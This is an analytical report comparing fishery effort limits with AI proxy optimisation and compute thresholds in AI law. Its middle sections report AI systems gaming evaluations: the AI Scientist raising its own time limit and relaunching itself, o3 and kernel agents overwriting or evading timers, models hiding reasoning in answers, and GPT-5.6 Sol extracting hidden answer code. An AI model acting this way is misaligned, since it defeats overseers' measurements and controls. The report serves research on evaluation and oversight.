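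Wang and Huang also suggest that above some threshold of capability, a system would start to put effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that further gains in capability could then leave the developer worse off. They call this a conjecture. It assumes that the coverage of evaluation stays the same or shrinks as systems become more capable, and that systems can strategically weaken evaluation. They haven't proved that there is a single threshold above which weakening evaluation becomes worth the effort.

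Carlos Rafael's control of both sets of catch records had a similar effect, but that control depended on which businesses he owned and had little to do with how well his boats caught fish. In a fishery, a high shadow price is more likely than a more capable boat to lead someone to undermine the measurements.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider objectives that the designer fixes in advance and that score only outcomes, not the actions that lead to them. They argue that an untrained robot is harmless because it falls over and stays there, but a very capable system can find outcomes that score well and that nobody wants. In one of their examples, developers score a coding agent for an electricity grid on the number of outages and on simulation tests. Protective shutdowns cause most outages, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds.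 It then changes the simulator so that its code still passes.

They prove that avoiding catastrophe requires the designer to supply a minimum amount of information:

bits needed ≥ D ÷ p

Here p is the highest chance that a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome, and D grows as safe outcomes become rarer. If the designer needs an average value of 0.5 and pursuing an arbitrary objective would give about 0.01, D is about 2.3 bits. With p at one in a million, the minimum is then only about 290 kilobytes. Marklund and colleagues consider the requirement prohibitive because they think that specifying one safe outcome might take terabytes and that the designer would need millions or billions of such outcomes.

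The proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. But somebody who objects to one blackout will object to a similar one, so Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes. They argue that the requirement stays large because outcomes in a group are about equally attainable. That seems doubtful for a group such as "the grid carries on much as before". If a capable agent could nearly always bring about some member of that group, p would be close to 1 and the requirement would shrink to a few bits.

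They also prove a more hopeful result, which they call Goldilocks' Law. However little information the designer supplies, some proxy combined with some limited amount of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen without any information. Developers limit optimisation in this way when they stop training early or keep a language model close to its earlier version. The website example follows the same pattern, since five units of revenue are better than either none or twenty. But the theorem doesn't show that every proxy helps, or establish how much optimisation is right or how large the gain will be.

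More capable boats do more harm under a limit on fishing days, but not under a catch limit that counts every fish killed.

### Evidence that would count against the theories

No observation can refute a proof, but it can show that an assumption doesn't hold in a particular fishery or AI system.

| Claim | Assumption at stake | What a fishery would have to show | What a trained system would have to show |
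|---|---|---|---|
| Optimising an incomplete score eventually does harm (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell) | The agent can always gain by giving up more of what the score omits | Effective effort levels off under an unrevised limit, even when the return to fishing is high | Unscored qualities hold steady however long training continues |
| Agents neglect what nobody measures (Wang and Huang) | Measured and unmeasured qualities compete for the same effort | Owners under a limit invest no more in unlimited gear than similar owners without one | The same model does no worse on unscored qualities when it has more tools |
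| Very strict selection backfires (El-Mhamdi and Hoang) | Large gaps between measure and goal are common enough to dominate the top scores | Boats with the best records also do best when independent observers check them | True quality keeps rising as developers choose the top scorer from more attempts |
| Capable systems weaken their own evaluation (Wang and Huang, a conjecture) | Hiding faults eventually pays better than improving the work | False records are no more common where they would be most profitable | Evaluators judge the work of stronger systems as accurately as that of weaker ones |
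| A fixed objective leads to catastrophe (Marklund and colleagues) | Knowing which outcomes are safe reveals little about unfamiliar ones | No close equivalent, since no fleet approaches the necessary capability | Limited feedback reliably identifies unfamiliar outcomes as safe or unsafe |

The flat catch per day in the Pacific tuna fishery comes closest to evidence of the first kind, since the day limit leaves many inputs unrestricted. But catch per day may have stayed flat because the island countries' other rules limited enough of the right inputs, not because owners had stopped looking for substitutes.

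## AI systems working under limits on time, length and resources

*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a system, built by the company Sakana AI and two universities, that does machine-learning research by itself, from the first idea to the finished paper. The system could edit the code for its experiments, and the developers limited each run to two hours. When some experiments hit the limit, the system raised it to four hours instead of making the code faster. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which quotes the developers' account, also describes a case where the system made a script launch itself again, and the copies kept launching more copies.

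The environment enforced the two-hour limit, but the system could edit the file that set it. Raising the limit was an open breach, because anyone reading the code could see the change. If the clock restarted with each launch, relaunching the script exploited the way the limit was defined. The case shows that such behaviour can happen but not how common it is, and the developers say the system did it only occasionally.

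### Coding tasks scored on speed

Most of the numbers in later studies come from tasks where faster code earns a higher score. These tasks usually set no maximum running time, so they test how a model responds to a measure more than how it responds to a limit.

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes training a language model on the 250 tasks of the KernelBench benchmark to write faster programs for graphics processors. The model's reward was the running time of a reference program divided by that of its own program. The benchmark's timer measured only work in the processor's main queue. In an early version, 82 of the 250 programs put work in extra queues, which the timer ignored. The reported speedup was 18-fold, but the computation was no faster. The finished system, trained with a corrected timer and other safeguards, had an average speedup of 3.12-fold and a median of 1.42-fold.

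The model also found ways to do less work. Some programs returned a placeholder and did the calculation only when the benchmark checked the answer, after timing had ended. Others shrank the problem or reused earlier results.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, found similar behaviour in OpenAI's model o3. In one task, o3 had to speed up a script that trains a language model while leaving the trained model almost unchanged. According to the instructions in a replication published by BlueDot, the agent could change anything in its working folder, and its score depended on how many seconds the script took. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that o3 gamed this task in all 21 runs, for example by preparing the answer in advance so that the script seemed very fast. On a task that asked for a fast graphics program, o3 copied the grader's answer or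 overwrote its timer in 6 of 24 runs.

METR then tested whether instructions would help, using 20 runs for each version of the prompt. With the original prompt, o3 planned to game the training task in 80 per cent of runs. It did so in 95 per cent of runs when asked to use only methods the designer probably intended, 80 per cent when asked not to cheat, and 70 per cent when asked not to reward hack. With so few runs, a difference of two or three runs could be chance, but instructions alone didn't stop the behaviour.

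These rates come from tasks that were unusually easy to game. On METR's wider set of software tasks, o3 gamed only 0.7 per cent of 1,087 runs. METR suggests that o3 gamed the speed tasks more often because it could see their whole scoring function, or because they were harder.

Similar exploits have continued to appear. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) describes agents hiding work from the timer, and *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026) reports programs that appeared to run more than 1,000 times faster because they returned saved outputs.

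### Limits on reasoning

Many language models write out long reasoning before they answer. This improves accuracy on hard problems but takes time and money, so developers try to make models reason less. They measure the length of the reasoning in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

A training method called AutoThink rewards a model for leaving its reasoning section empty. *Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines this method. A response counts as "non-thinking" if it starts with the marker that closes the reasoning section, whatever the model writes afterwards. In the reward scheme that Gan and colleagues adapted from AutoThink, a non-thinking response earns 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, while a thinking response earns 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

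Suppose a model is right 80 per cent of the time with reasoning and 50 per cent without it.

| What the model does | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Reasons in the reasoning section | 0.8 |
| Answers directly | 0.5 |
| Leaves the reasoning section empty and reasons in the answer | 1.4 |

Training therefore favours moving the reasoning into the answer, as happened with AutoThink. After its first stage of training, responses labelled non-thinking averaged 10,845 tokens on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 11,976 for responses labelled thinking. The model replaced reasoning tokens, which the reward discouraged, with answer tokens, which were unlimited, and a loose definition made this input substitution easier.

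Substitution can also happen when the environment enforces the limit. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, trained three sizes of Qwen3, a model that can work with or without a reasoning section. They turned reasoning off by putting an empty reasoning section in every prompt, then rewarded correct answers to mathematics problems. In the largest model, accuracy rose from 17 to 43 per cent and responses grew from about 2,700 to 7,200 tokens. The number of expressions such as "wait" and "let me check" rose from 1.3 to 13 per response. Before this training, the model scored 74 per cent with reasoning turned on.

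The longer answers might simply have been better explained. To check, Zhu and colleagues identified the part of the model's internal activity that differs between the two modes. Resetting that part to its value in the original model removed 75 per cent of the gain in accuracy. In a similar study, *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) attributed 42 to 79 per cent of the gain to reasoning the models could already do in thinking mode. That range covers only the nine trained versions, out of fifteen examined, that had both improved and moved towards thinking mode.

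The Qwen3 models broke no rule, because Zhu and colleagues never penalised long answers. Similarly, a wide boat doesn't break a limit on length. Training may not be the only cause, since *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) found that models of this type only partly stop reasoning when told to.

| Case | What was limited or measured | Response | Enforced or only stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist raises its time limit | Two hours per run | Breach, but not hidden | Enforced by code the system could edit |
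| AI Scientist relaunches its script | Two hours per run | Exploiting the definition, if the clock restarts | Enforced by code the system could edit |
| o3 on speed tasks (METR) | Running time | Exploiting the measurement; overwriting the timer is closer to hidden breach | Measured by a grader within o3's reach; the ban on cheating was only stated |
| Programs using extra queues (Li and colleagues) | Running time | Exploiting the measurement | Measured by a timer that missed some of the work |
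| AutoThink's first stage (Gan and colleagues) | Use of the reasoning section | Input substitution | Encouraged by the reward, which depended on the opening marker |
| Qwen3 with reasoning off (Zhu and colleagues) | Use of the reasoning section | Input substitution | Enforced by the prompt |

None of these studies tightened a limit step by step and measured how much more of an unrestricted input the model used, so none provides an elasticity like the one Dupont estimated for salmon boats. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they tested only one limit, set at zero. By reasoning in its answers, their largest model recovered 26 points of the 57-percentage-point accuracy gap between the two modes.

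### How cheating distorts a measurement

Gaming also makes it hard to tell how capable a model is. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. In an evaluation published in June, METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

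| How METR scores cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

A model's measured success rate depends on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose a model attempts ten tasks, honestly solves four, honestly fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 67 per cent if the evaluator discards those attempts, and 80 per cent if cheating counts as success. Counting cheating as failure gives too low a figure if the model could have solved some of those tasks honestly, and counting it as success gives too high a figure if it could not. Discarding the attempts works only if the remaining tasks are similar to the ones removed.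 In METR's case, discarding them left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. The model's ranking also depends on which figure is used. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* puts 11.3 hours roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours would be far ahead. METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had the right to approve METR's post, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

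### Raising a penalty until the limit holds

Constrained reinforcement learning builds the limit into training. The developers choose a cost they can measure, such as tokens per response, and train the model to maximise

reward − λ × (measured cost − limit).

They start with a small penalty, λ, and measure the average cost. They raise λ if the cost is above the limit and lower it if the cost is below. They repeat this during training until the average cost meets the limit or λ falls to zero because the limit no longer matters.

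Suppose a model's accuracy with L tokens is 1 − 200/L, and the limit is 1,000 tokens. If the penalty per token, λ, is 0.00005, the best length is 2,000 tokens, which gives 90 per cent accuracy. That is over the limit, so the developers raise λ to 0.0002, which reduces the best length to 1,000 tokens and accuracy to 80 per cent. The final λ is the shadow price of a token, because one more token would add 0.0002 to accuracy.

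A tighter limit means a higher λ, so training also rewards the model more for reducing the measured cost, even if the real cost stays the same. If the developers count only tokens in the reasoning section, training will push the model to move its reasoning into the answer. The limit also applies only to the average, so individual responses can be much longer.

The evidence comes mainly from simpler length penalties. A common version gives a correct answer a reward of 1 − γ × its length in tokens, and a wrong answer zero. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that adding such a penalty often makes models less accurate, partly because it doesn't suit questions of different difficulty. If γ is 0.0001, a correct answer of 10,000 tokens gets zero, the same as a wrong one, so training doesn't reward the model for solving problems that need answers that long. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard*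 (2025) reports that accuracy collapses when such a penalty is too strong and answers become shorter than the model needs.

Some methods adjust the length penalty or the limit. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes a method by Su and Cardie that changes the penalty during training based on the model's accuracy, not on whether its output has met a length limit. Another method, by Aggarwal and Welleck, trains a model to keep to a number of tokens stated in the prompt.

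### Putting the limit out of the system's reach

The AI Scientist's developers could have enforced the time limit with a separate program that the system had no permission to change. To stop the system from gaining time by relaunching its script, that program would also have to add up the time used by every copy and stop them all when the total reached the limit.

Speed benchmarks have begun to protect their measurements from the programs they test. *CANN Bench* (2026), which tests programs written for Ascend AI chips, gives the evaluator control of everything involved in the measurement, as a principle, and rejects a run if the timer is no longer reliable. *SOL-ExecBench* runs submitted programs in separate processes and checks for work outside the main queue. One task in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) refills the inputs before every timed run and checks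 the output each time, which closed a loophole that had let programs return saved answers.

Li and colleagues also concluded that instructions alone would not stop programs from using extra queues, so they made the timer wait for every queue to finish. *Agentic Kernel Optimization* instead put rules against gaming into every agent's initial prompt. The results for o3 give reason to doubt that such rules are enough, though newer models may follow them better.

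External enforcement is limited because somebody has to know what to protect. Li and colleagues say that developers can't anticipate these exploits and discover them only during training. Enforcement also does little against substitution. Zhu and colleagues' models, for example, never had a usable reasoning section and reasoned in their answers instead.

A hard cap on the whole response would stop that, but it would also cut off answers to difficult questions. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) tries to separate thinking and non-thinking modes by giving each its own parts of the network. Answers in non-thinking mode became shorter, contained much less reasoning, and were more accurate in the main tests. But the paper acknowledges that less leaked reasoning doesn't by itself guarantee short or accurate answers.

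### Using several measures at once

A second measure can cover what the first one misses. Gan and colleagues kept AutoThink's opening marker but added a cap on the length of non-thinking responses. The cap has to vary by question, because a limit long enough for writing out the solution to a hard problem also leaves room to reason about an easy one. An earlier method, AdaptThink, used the same cap for every question, and its non-thinking responses still averaged between 4,076 and 6,549 tokens on the competition problems, depending on its settings.

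Gan and colleagues set the cap for each question by having the model answer it several times. They averaged the lengths of the solutions that the model wrote after using the reasoning section, then doubled that average. A non-thinking response that exceeded the cap earned −2 even if it was correct. In the earlier example, a response with reasoning in the answer would therefore earn −2 instead of 1.4 if it exceeded the cap.

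Non-thinking responses on the competition problems fell to an average of 995 tokens, but there were few of them, because the model now skipped the reasoning section only 1.7 per cent of the time. Non-thinking responses were similarly short on a set of Olympiad problems, averaging 937 tokens, and the model skipped the section 20.7 per cent of the time. Across five sets of problems, average response length was 5,893 tokens, down from 12,736 for the original model, while accuracy rose from 37 to 41 per cent.

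For speed tasks, *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) calculates the shortest time in which the hardware could do the required work. A program that appears to finish in less time must have skipped some of the work. A second AI model also reviews the code, because a program can skip work and still take longer than the minimum.

METR's checks on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, show why one detection method may not be enough. A search for unusually high scores found three gamed runs, and an AI monitor found four. Only two runs were in both groups, so each method missed at least one run that the other found. If the methods miss cases independently, the best estimate of the total is 3 × 4 ÷ 2 = 6, one more than the five they found between them, but the numbers are too small for that estimate to be reliable.

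Each added measure can also become a target. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that encouraged longer reasoning on hard questions, and the model began repeating itself to lengthen its reasoning. A penalty for repetition reduced the problem, but had to be stronger when accuracy was low. METR warns that penalising a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating may teach it to avoid detection, and suggests fixing the scoring function instead.

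### Optimising less hard

Developers can also limit how strongly training favours the highest scores. Li and colleagues expressed each reward as its distance from the average, in standard deviations, and capped that distance at 1.5. Suppose a model writes 16 programs, 15 of them no faster than the reference and one with a false 18-fold speedup. The false result is about 3.9 standard deviations above the average, so the cap reduces its reward by more than half. But it still earns the highest reward in the group, so training favours the exploit. The cap would also reduce the reward for a real speedup of that size.

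Li and colleagues used the cap together with a corrected timer and an AI model that checked sudden jumps in reward, so their final results don't show how much the cap contributed.

Training can also penalise a model for moving away from its earlier version. Theory suggests this is one of the restraints that can make an imperfect proxy useful. Zhu and colleagues applied such a penalty with a small weight of 0.001, and their models still reasoned in their answers. A stronger penalty might have prevented this, but would probably have reduced the gain in accuracy.

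### Limiting what else a model learns from gaming

If a model learns to game its training tasks, it may also start to behave badly in unrelated situations, for example by deceiving users. Jose and Stastny tested whether developers could prevent this by first teaching the model that gaming is acceptable, so that it would not associate gaming with behaving badly in general.

In *Shallow Beliefs* (September 2026), Jose and Stastny trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 artificial documents that described reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find and fix weaknesses. They then trained it on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, which the model could pass by gaming. For comparison, they gave the original model the same programming training without the documents. They scored misbehaviour in several other settings, including one where the model could frame a colleague for a legal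 violation.

The documents led the model to express approval of reward hacking, even when challenged, but didn't prevent the wider misbehaviour. After the model learned to game the tests, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 in four training runs with the documents, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 in five runs without them. It also learned to game the tests faster with the documents. Jose and Stastny suggest that the documents may have strengthened the link between reward hacking and bad behaviour that they were meant to break.

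Telling the model in its instructions during the programming training that gaming was acceptable worked much better. Those models still gamed the tests, but their misbehaviour scores were close to those of models that had never learned to game them. However, Jose and Stastny cite another group that found no measurable benefit from such instructions in the models it tested. Their own experiment used one model and one set of tasks, and they acknowledge that more documents or better-designed ones might have worked.

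## Using training compute as a proxy for AI risk

Lawmakers who want to supervise the riskiest AI models can't observe how dangerous a model will be before its developer has trained it. The European Union and three US states therefore use training compute as a proxy. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers have extra legal duties for models that exceed a set number.

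Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that operations are unusually easy to count. One Nvidia A100 chip running at its full speed of 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 of them in a week, so a training run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy a thousand such chips for about a year. Developers can also work out the total in advance. A common rule of thumb is

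training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data,

where parameters are the numbers inside the model that training adjusts. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of data needs about 9 × 10^24 FLOP.

Compute has also tracked capability. As developers train models with more compute, the models' prediction errors fall fairly smoothly, and models with fewer errors tend to do better on practical tasks. But Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy for risk", because each link in the chain from compute to errors to capability to risk holds only roughly. If each link had a correlation of 0.9 and their inaccuracies were independent, the correlation between compute and risk would be only about 0.73.

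### The thresholds and what they trigger

| Law | Threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | In force |
| California, SB 53 | 10^26 FLOP, and $500 million in yearly revenue for most duties | In force |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10^26 FLOP | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 10^26 FLOP, and $500 million in yearly revenue for the heaviest duties | Main duties start in January 2028 |
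| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10^26 FLOP | Revoked in January 2025 |

The US order is no longer in force, but the three states kept its compute threshold. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a more recent federal order sets up a voluntary scheme and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much compute brings a model into the scheme.

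None of these laws forbids a larger model. In the EU, a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold must notify the European Commission, test the model, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan (2026), *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Illinois will add a yearly independent audit, according to National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance*.

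A developer's incentive to stay below the threshold therefore equals what these duties would cost it. Suppose they cost $5 million. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^26 FLOP training run costs about $70 million. A developer planning a run of 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP could cut it by a tenth and avoid the duties while losing little capability, but one planning 10^27 would have to give up nine-tenths of its training compute to save the same $5 million. If the duties matter to developers, some models should bunch just under the threshold, as Dutch trawlers do just below 24 metres, while the largest developers cross it.

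The incentive is stronger at the EU's threshold, where the training run costs only about $7 million. It is weak for smaller companies in California and Illinois because the revenue test already exempts them from the heaviest duties. OpenAI endorsed the Illinois law even though it will have to comply with it, which suggests that it either considers the duties a small burden or prefers them to the alternatives.

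### Substitutes for counted training

A developer who wants a capable model below the threshold can use a larger model to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. Laws typically count only the compute used to train the smaller model. Epoch AI, a research organisation, discusses distillation in a 2025 post written with policy writers from Google DeepMind. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of its training compute.

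A developer has to train the larger model first, and may therefore already have duties for it. This is less certain if the developer uses the model only internally. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, says the EU threshold requires oversight only when a model goes on the EU market. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, cites a legal analysis concluding instead that the EU AI Act covers internal use, with narrow exceptions. California's law explicitly requires safety frameworks to cover internal use.

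A developer can also train an existing model further. OpenAI's o1 scored 77 per cent on a set of difficult science questions, compared with 48 per cent for GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that OpenAI made o1 by training GPT-4o to reason, using less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original training compute, though o1 also used more compute to answer each question. Epoch AI thinks that using the same compute for more of the original kind of training would have made almost no difference. If its guess is right, o1's total under a law that counts all training operations would be less than 10 per cent higher than GPT-4o's.

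The remaining substitute for training compute is inference compute, the computing done when somebody uses the model. Ord cites research in which ten times more inference compute improved performance about as much as three to ten times more training compute. At those rates, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP would need between 10 and 125 times more inference compute to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP. That may be possible, although the gains often level off after a few tenfold increases.

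Whether the replacement saves money depends on how often people use the model. Suppose an answer normally costs one cent and the smaller model needs 100 times as much computing to match the larger one, so each answer costs 99 cents more. The smaller training run saves about $63 million, so the developer saves money overall only if the model gives fewer than about 64 million answers. A popular chatbot would pass that number quickly, so the replacement makes more sense for somebody with a few important tasks. Ord points out that this could include a person seeking information about chemical or biological weapons.

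Ansari's survey, published in September 2026, examined only three threshold regimes: the EU Act, the revoked US order and a non-statutory British code. It found that all three count training compute and that none attaches a duty to inference. The state laws, which the survey didn't include, also define the models they cover by training compute. According to Ord, however, the code of practice that accompanies the EU Act requires developers to account for inference compute when they assess a model. More inference compute can therefore affect how a developer tests a model already above the threshold, but it can't bring a smaller model within the law.

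Developers would have good reasons to use these methods even if there were no threshold. Epoch AI says they distill models because small models are faster and cheaper to run. A rise in distillation after a law takes effect would therefore be poor evidence that developers were avoiding the threshold, just as extra hooks on Faroese longlines were poor evidence against the limit on fishing days.

### Algorithmic progress as effort creep

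Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less training. This resembles effort creep, because each counted operation becomes more productive just as each fishing day did. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, a model that took 10^26 FLOP will need only 10^25 after

log 10 ÷ log r years.

| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Years until 10^25 FLOP matches today's 10^26 |
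|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 2.5 |
| Threefold | 2.1 |
| Sixfold | 1.3 |

The 2.5-fold rate comes from research cited in *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article. That research found that better algorithms for image recognition and for language models contributed as much as a doubling of training compute every nine months. The other two rates are assumptions, included to show how much the answer depends on the speed of progress.

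The speed of this progress is very uncertain. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements made after the main training run can help as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute. A single improvement equivalent to ten times more compute would close the gap between 10^25 and 10^26 at once. The average yearly rate may therefore be a poor guide to the next two years, as it was for Norwegian lobster traps.

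However, the largest training runs are growing, so a fixed threshold can cover more large models even as it misses a growing number of capable small ones. The law journal article reports that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and May 2024. At that rate, a frontier developer that used 10^26 FLOP this year would use at least 1.6 × 10^27 in two years. Only a handful of models exceeded 10^26 FLOP in mid-2026, but Mondaq reports projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

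In a fishery, creep tells the regulator to cut the number of days. Lawmakers can't tell which way to move a compute threshold until they decide what it should hold constant. Starting from 10^26 FLOP, two years of change at the rates above would give very different answers. (The cost row uses Heim and Koessler's figure that the operations a dollar buys double every 2.1 years.)

| What the lawmaker wants to hold constant | Threshold after two years |
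|---|---|
| The capability of a model at the threshold | 1.6 × 10^25 |
| The cost of a training run at the threshold | 1.9 × 10^26 |
| The gap between the threshold and the largest training runs | 1.6 to 2.5 × 10^27 |

A lawmaker worried about what a model can do would choose the first row. But by then many more companies could afford to cross that threshold, and someone would have to supervise them all.

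### Whether compute still works as a first filter

Heim and Koessler consider the compute threshold hard to circumvent because a developer who trains with less compute will generally get a less capable, and therefore less risky, model. Avoiding the legal duties in this way achieves part of the law's purpose. By contrast, a boat owner who responds to a length limit by building a wider hull still catches the fish. Heim and Koessler regard better algorithms as natural progress, not circumvention.

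Their argument assumes that the model's design and training method stay the same. It works well against a developer who simply trains for less time, but less well against distillation or reasoning training, which change the training method.

They also say that compute should serve only as a first filter. Regulators would use it to choose which models to examine more closely, then use more precise tests to decide what precautions the developer must take. This is a good answer to the complaint that the threshold covers harmless models, because a harmless model can pass the tests and its developer can drop any unnecessary precautions. But it doesn't help with dangerous models below the threshold, since nobody is required to examine them.

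Such models may already exist. Singer and Phillips-Robins point out in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* (2025) that the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek fell below California's threshold at the time. US government tests had found them far easier to hijack or to prompt into breaking their safety rules than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made a broader criticism in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and that more compute doesn't always mean more risk. She also objects that thresholds don't account for what happens when people use a model. Heim and Koessler reply that she neglects the limited purpose of a threshold.

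Epoch AI agrees with much of the criticism but doesn't want to abandon training compute as a measure. It expects the most advanced capabilities to keep appearing where developers spend the most compute, and notes that auditors can check the figure afterwards and compare it between companies. It worries that the operations counted under a law may account for less and less of a model's capability, in which case adjusting the threshold won't be enough.

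On this evidence, a compute threshold is still a reasonable way to identify the companies at the frontier. It is less reliable for finding every model that could do serious harm, and it misses more of them as smaller models improve.

Training compute can be audited in principle, but in practice it mostly is not. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and Britain all relied on figures reported by developers and had no independent technical means of checking them.

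### Repairing the threshold

One fix is to count more of the compute used to develop a model. The EU AI Act's preamble includes fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data, and California's count includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler opposed this in 2024, arguing that fine-tuning usually added about 1 per cent to the total and that developers would have to repeat the measurement for every new version of a model.

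The objection about size is weaker now. Ord cites a report that xAI used about as much compute for reinforcement learning on Grok 4 as for the model's original training, so counting only the original training would miss about half the total. The objection about repeated measurement still applies. Even a cumulative count can miss the compute used to train a larger model for distillation, or to train the separate models that score answers during reinforcement learning.

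Lawmakers can instead write rules for specific substitutes for large training runs, such as fine-tuning and distillation. A California State Assembly analysis of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, describes a separate threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a model that the bill already covered. A&O Shearman's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety And Education Act* (2026) reports that the New York act, as signed in December 2025, covered models distilled from a frontier model if the computing cost more than $5 million. New York has since amended the act. Such a clause covers distillation directly, but developers can avoid it by keeping the computing cost to $5 million or less.

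The obvious response to creep is to update the rules periodically. From 2027, California's technology department must report every year on whether the definitions need to change. Singer and Phillips-Robins see this review as a response to capable models that need less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) presents it as a response to the growing number of models above that threshold. The threshold would have to be lowered to address the first problem and raised to address the second.

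According to another California State Assembly analysis, the department's review can also lead only to advice to the legislature, since legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covers. The EU can amend its threshold, but the Act contains no formula for doing so. Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues have proposed raising it to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. If the EU raised it to that level after training efficiency had grown 2.5-fold a year for two years, a model just under the new threshold could match one that would have needed about 63 times the old threshold at the start of those two years. That might be acceptable if testing had shown such models to be safe.

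Lawmakers can also add a second criterion, whose effect depends on whether it is joined to the first with "and" or "or". California imposes most of its duties only on companies that meet both a 10^26 FLOP threshold and a $500 million revenue threshold. Legislators added the revenue test, initially set at $100 million, to protect start-ups, and later raised it to address opponents' concerns. A company with $400 million in revenue can therefore train a model of any size and have only the lighter duties. In the EU, the extra duties apply to a model if it exceeds 10^25 FLOP or if the Commission designates it because of its capabilities. The Commission can therefore apply them to a small but dangerous model, which Ord says California's law doesn't allow.

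Capability tests are a better guide to risk than compute, but a regulator can't run them until the model exists. Heim and Koessler add that a developer might adjust a model's score on a particular test to avoid regulation without making the model much less capable. Test results can also be ambiguous. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ran from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how it scored cheating, so whether the model passed a legal threshold of 24 hours would have depended on the scoring method. The number of users is easier to measure and indicates how many people a failure could affect, but nobody knows it before release.

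*Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, listed which companies the law should apply to as one of the choices California still had to make.

### Limits on chip performance

US export controls on AI chips show what can happen when a threshold blocks a sale instead of triggering duties. In October 2022 the Commerce Department began to require a licence to export the most advanced chips to China. The rule covered a chip if it met two conditions:

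- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more
- its processing speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, came to 4,800 or more

Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Its data rate was exactly 600, and its 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second gave a score of 312 × 16 = 4,992. Nvidia then offered Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing speed but a data rate of 400. The rule covered only chips that met both conditions, so lowering the data rate was enough to exempt the A800.

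The A800 wasn't a perfect replacement for the A100, since slower connections between chips make it harder for many of them to work together on one training run. But it kept all the A100's processing power, and Nvidia had reduced only the connection speed, the feature it could cut with the least loss.

In October 2023 the department dropped the data rate from the test. It kept the limit of 4,800 on processing performance, which brought the A800 under control, and added a measure called performance density:

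performance density = processing performance ÷ area of the chip

The new density measure was meant to cover small chips that each fall below 4,800 but that a buyer could combine. Ansari notes that the controls assume buyers can be stopped from combining weaker chips but don't provide a way to stop them. The measure also gives designers another quantity to adjust, because they can lower a chip's density by making it larger without changing its performance.

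AI developers may not redesign their training as quickly as Nvidia redesigned its chips. A chip maker above the limit could lose its sales in a large market, while a developer above a training threshold can still sell its model after meeting the duties. If lawmakers made those duties much more expensive, or turned the threshold into a ban, developers would have more reason to redesign their training to stay below it.
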